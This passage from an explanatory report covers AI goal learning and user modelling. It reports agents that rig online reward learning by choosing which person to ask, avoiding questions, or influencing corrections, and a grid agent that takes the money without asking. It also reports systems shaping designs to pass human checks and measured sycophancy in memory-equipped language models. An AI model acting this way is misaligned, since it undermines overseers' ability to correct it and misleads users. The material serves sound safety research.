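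An AI system that learns its goal while pursuing it can have a reason to choose its questions badly. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A child asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easy and scores 10 points if banking is the goal. Becoming a doctor is hard and scores 1 point if medicine is the goal. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" scores more by asking the mother. Even if asking her took off 1 point, the child would get 9 instead of 1.

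The system's score for a plan shows where the problem comes from:

value = Σ P(*h* | plan) × Σ P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*)

Here *h* is everything that happens, including the answers, and *R* is a possible goal. *R*(*h*) is how well events turn out by that goal, and P(*R* | *h*) is the probability the system assigns to that goal after those events. The system's actions therefore affect both the outcome and which goal it uses to evaluate the outcome.

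Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions for avoiding this. A learning process is "unriggable" if no action changes, on average, which goal the system expects to learn. It is "uninfluenceable" if the answers only reveal what the environment has already determined. The learning process in the career example can meet both conditions, one or neither.

| What the child knows about the parents | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
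|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Yes | Yes |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

A learning process that meets the weaker condition can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is to win. If it can swap which colour it wants to win for each result before the toss, its goal becomes to lose, which is much easier. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the program has reversed the goal it was supposed to learn.

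A system that can influence its goal may also avoid asking what that goal should be. In one simulation, an agent on a small grid could ask either of two parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the score. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither and took the money. Because it still considered the two goals equally likely, it estimated its score at 4.9. Its score was −0.1 when measured by the goal that either parent would have named.

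They propose fixing this by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened under a fixed policy, such as what the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. The agent can then try to predict her answer but gains nothing by asking someone else.

For Sam, different wordings could work like the two parents. Suppose Sam would say yes to both "Do you want this done quickly?" and "Do you want this done carefully?" If speed is easier for the software to achieve and Sam's answer sets its goal, the software gains by asking the first question. If it instead treats the answer as evidence, and can already predict that Sam would say yes to either question, it learns nothing from the answer and so has no reason to ask.

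That solution assumes Sam already has a preference to discover. If Sam forms one while answering, designers have to decide in advance which wording counts. Fixing the wording stops the software from choosing the answer, but doesn't make the wording neutral.

The remedy also conflicts with letting people correct the AI. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the AI is running. An AI whose goals people can correct may therefore gain by influencing the corrections.

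### Should some AI systems have no model of people?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people. They imagine a system that designs a city's transport network, and the design looks good to the people who check it. This is fairly strong evidence that the design is good if the system knows nothing about human judgement, but weaker evidence if it has a detailed model of what people approve of, because it may have shaped the design to pass the check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

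They also worry that a small programming error could have worse effects in a system with a good model of people, because such a system is already close to one that can manipulate them. A sign error like the one in Carey's game could make a system that represents human values pursue their opposite, while the same error in a system built to solve puzzles would probably do less harm. An accurate record of what people value could also help outsiders threaten them.

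Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider these arguments decisive, and they raise several difficulties themselves. The main one is that an assistant is less useful if it doesn't represent people's wishes, because it can't serve them. Squeaky's software, for example, can't decide whether Sam needs a warning without estimating what Sam knows. An assistant can also pick up information about people from its task, since a transport network has to suit its passengers. Another difficulty is that people can make an AI safer by overseeing how it reasons, but their feedback teaches it what they approve of.

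Language models largely can't be kept from learning about people, because they are trained on text that people wrote. Deleting a user's profile doesn't remove what they have learned about people in general. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, some models agreed inappropriately in almost half of cases even without a profile.

The argument applies better to parts of a system. The software that plans Squeaky's route and checks its balance doesn't need a model of Sam. If a separate check rejects every plan that moves the robot with its arm out, those plans will be blocked even if Sam approves them.

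### What the remedies have been shown to do

**Modelling only task knowledge.** Grover and colleagues' software stores which rules a person knows and doesn't need their age, politics or personality. Leaving out personal facts might reduce sycophancy, since basic ones made one of Kelley and Riedl's models more open to users' opinions, but nobody seems to have tested a task-only user model for this. A task-only model wouldn't remove the danger in the opening example, where the software could exploit the missing arm rule. It also carries a privacy risk, because a list of safety rules that Sam doesn't know could damage Sam's career if a manager used it in a performance review.

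**Limiting what the AI stores or sees.** *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 models with invented memories about users. In the median model, memories from an unrelated part of life, such as health or relationships, inappropriately affected 53% of replies. The user's stored beliefs produced sycophancy in 97%. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, so these rates don't describe everyday use. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao et al., 2026) used the same cases to compare ways of presenting memories to seven models.

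| What the model received | Unrelated memories affected the reply | Model failed to use a helpful memory properly |
|---|---|---|
| All memories in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| All memories, sorted under flexible topic headings | About 47% | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar enough to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Withholding memories protected privacy better but greatly reduced usefulness. Sorting them helped a little with both but did almost nothing about sycophancy, which stayed at around 95%. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,700 cases of overused personal information, likewise found that existing fixes brought only limited improvement and often made personalisation worse.

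Changing what a memory contains worked better. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate memory test rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries were about as short as the notes, so the improvement didn't come from storing more text. But the method can't reconcile old summaries with new information, and the researchers expect it to work less well as conversations accumulate.

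**Showing the user model to the user.** Jain and colleagues suggest, but did not test, displaying the memory profile at the top of the chat and marking which details affected each reply. The TalkTuner dashboard helped some people notice the system's wrong guesses about them, but an accurate profile can also produce sycophancy. In Bensal and colleagues' conversations, the user really had expressed the misconception, so a user who read a note recording it might find nothing to correct. People who enjoy being agreed with also have little reason to look for the cause.

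**Testing answers under different wordings.** Software could ask Sam about speed in one question and care in another, and treat two yeses as a sign that Sam has no settled preference. This requires a second question, which Sam may answer just to be consistent with the first. Designers could avoid that by randomly giving people different wordings and comparing the results, but this would measure the wording's average effect, not its effect on Sam. No study described here has tried either method on an AI's questions about its user.

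A similar test works on the AI's own answers. Jain and colleagues suggest detecting sycophancy by comparing a reply that uses the person's context with one that doesn't. Some differences are legitimate, since Sam may need a longer explanation than an engineer would. But whether Squeaky will topple with its arm out doesn't depend on who is asking, so that answer shouldn't change when the software removes Sam's profile.
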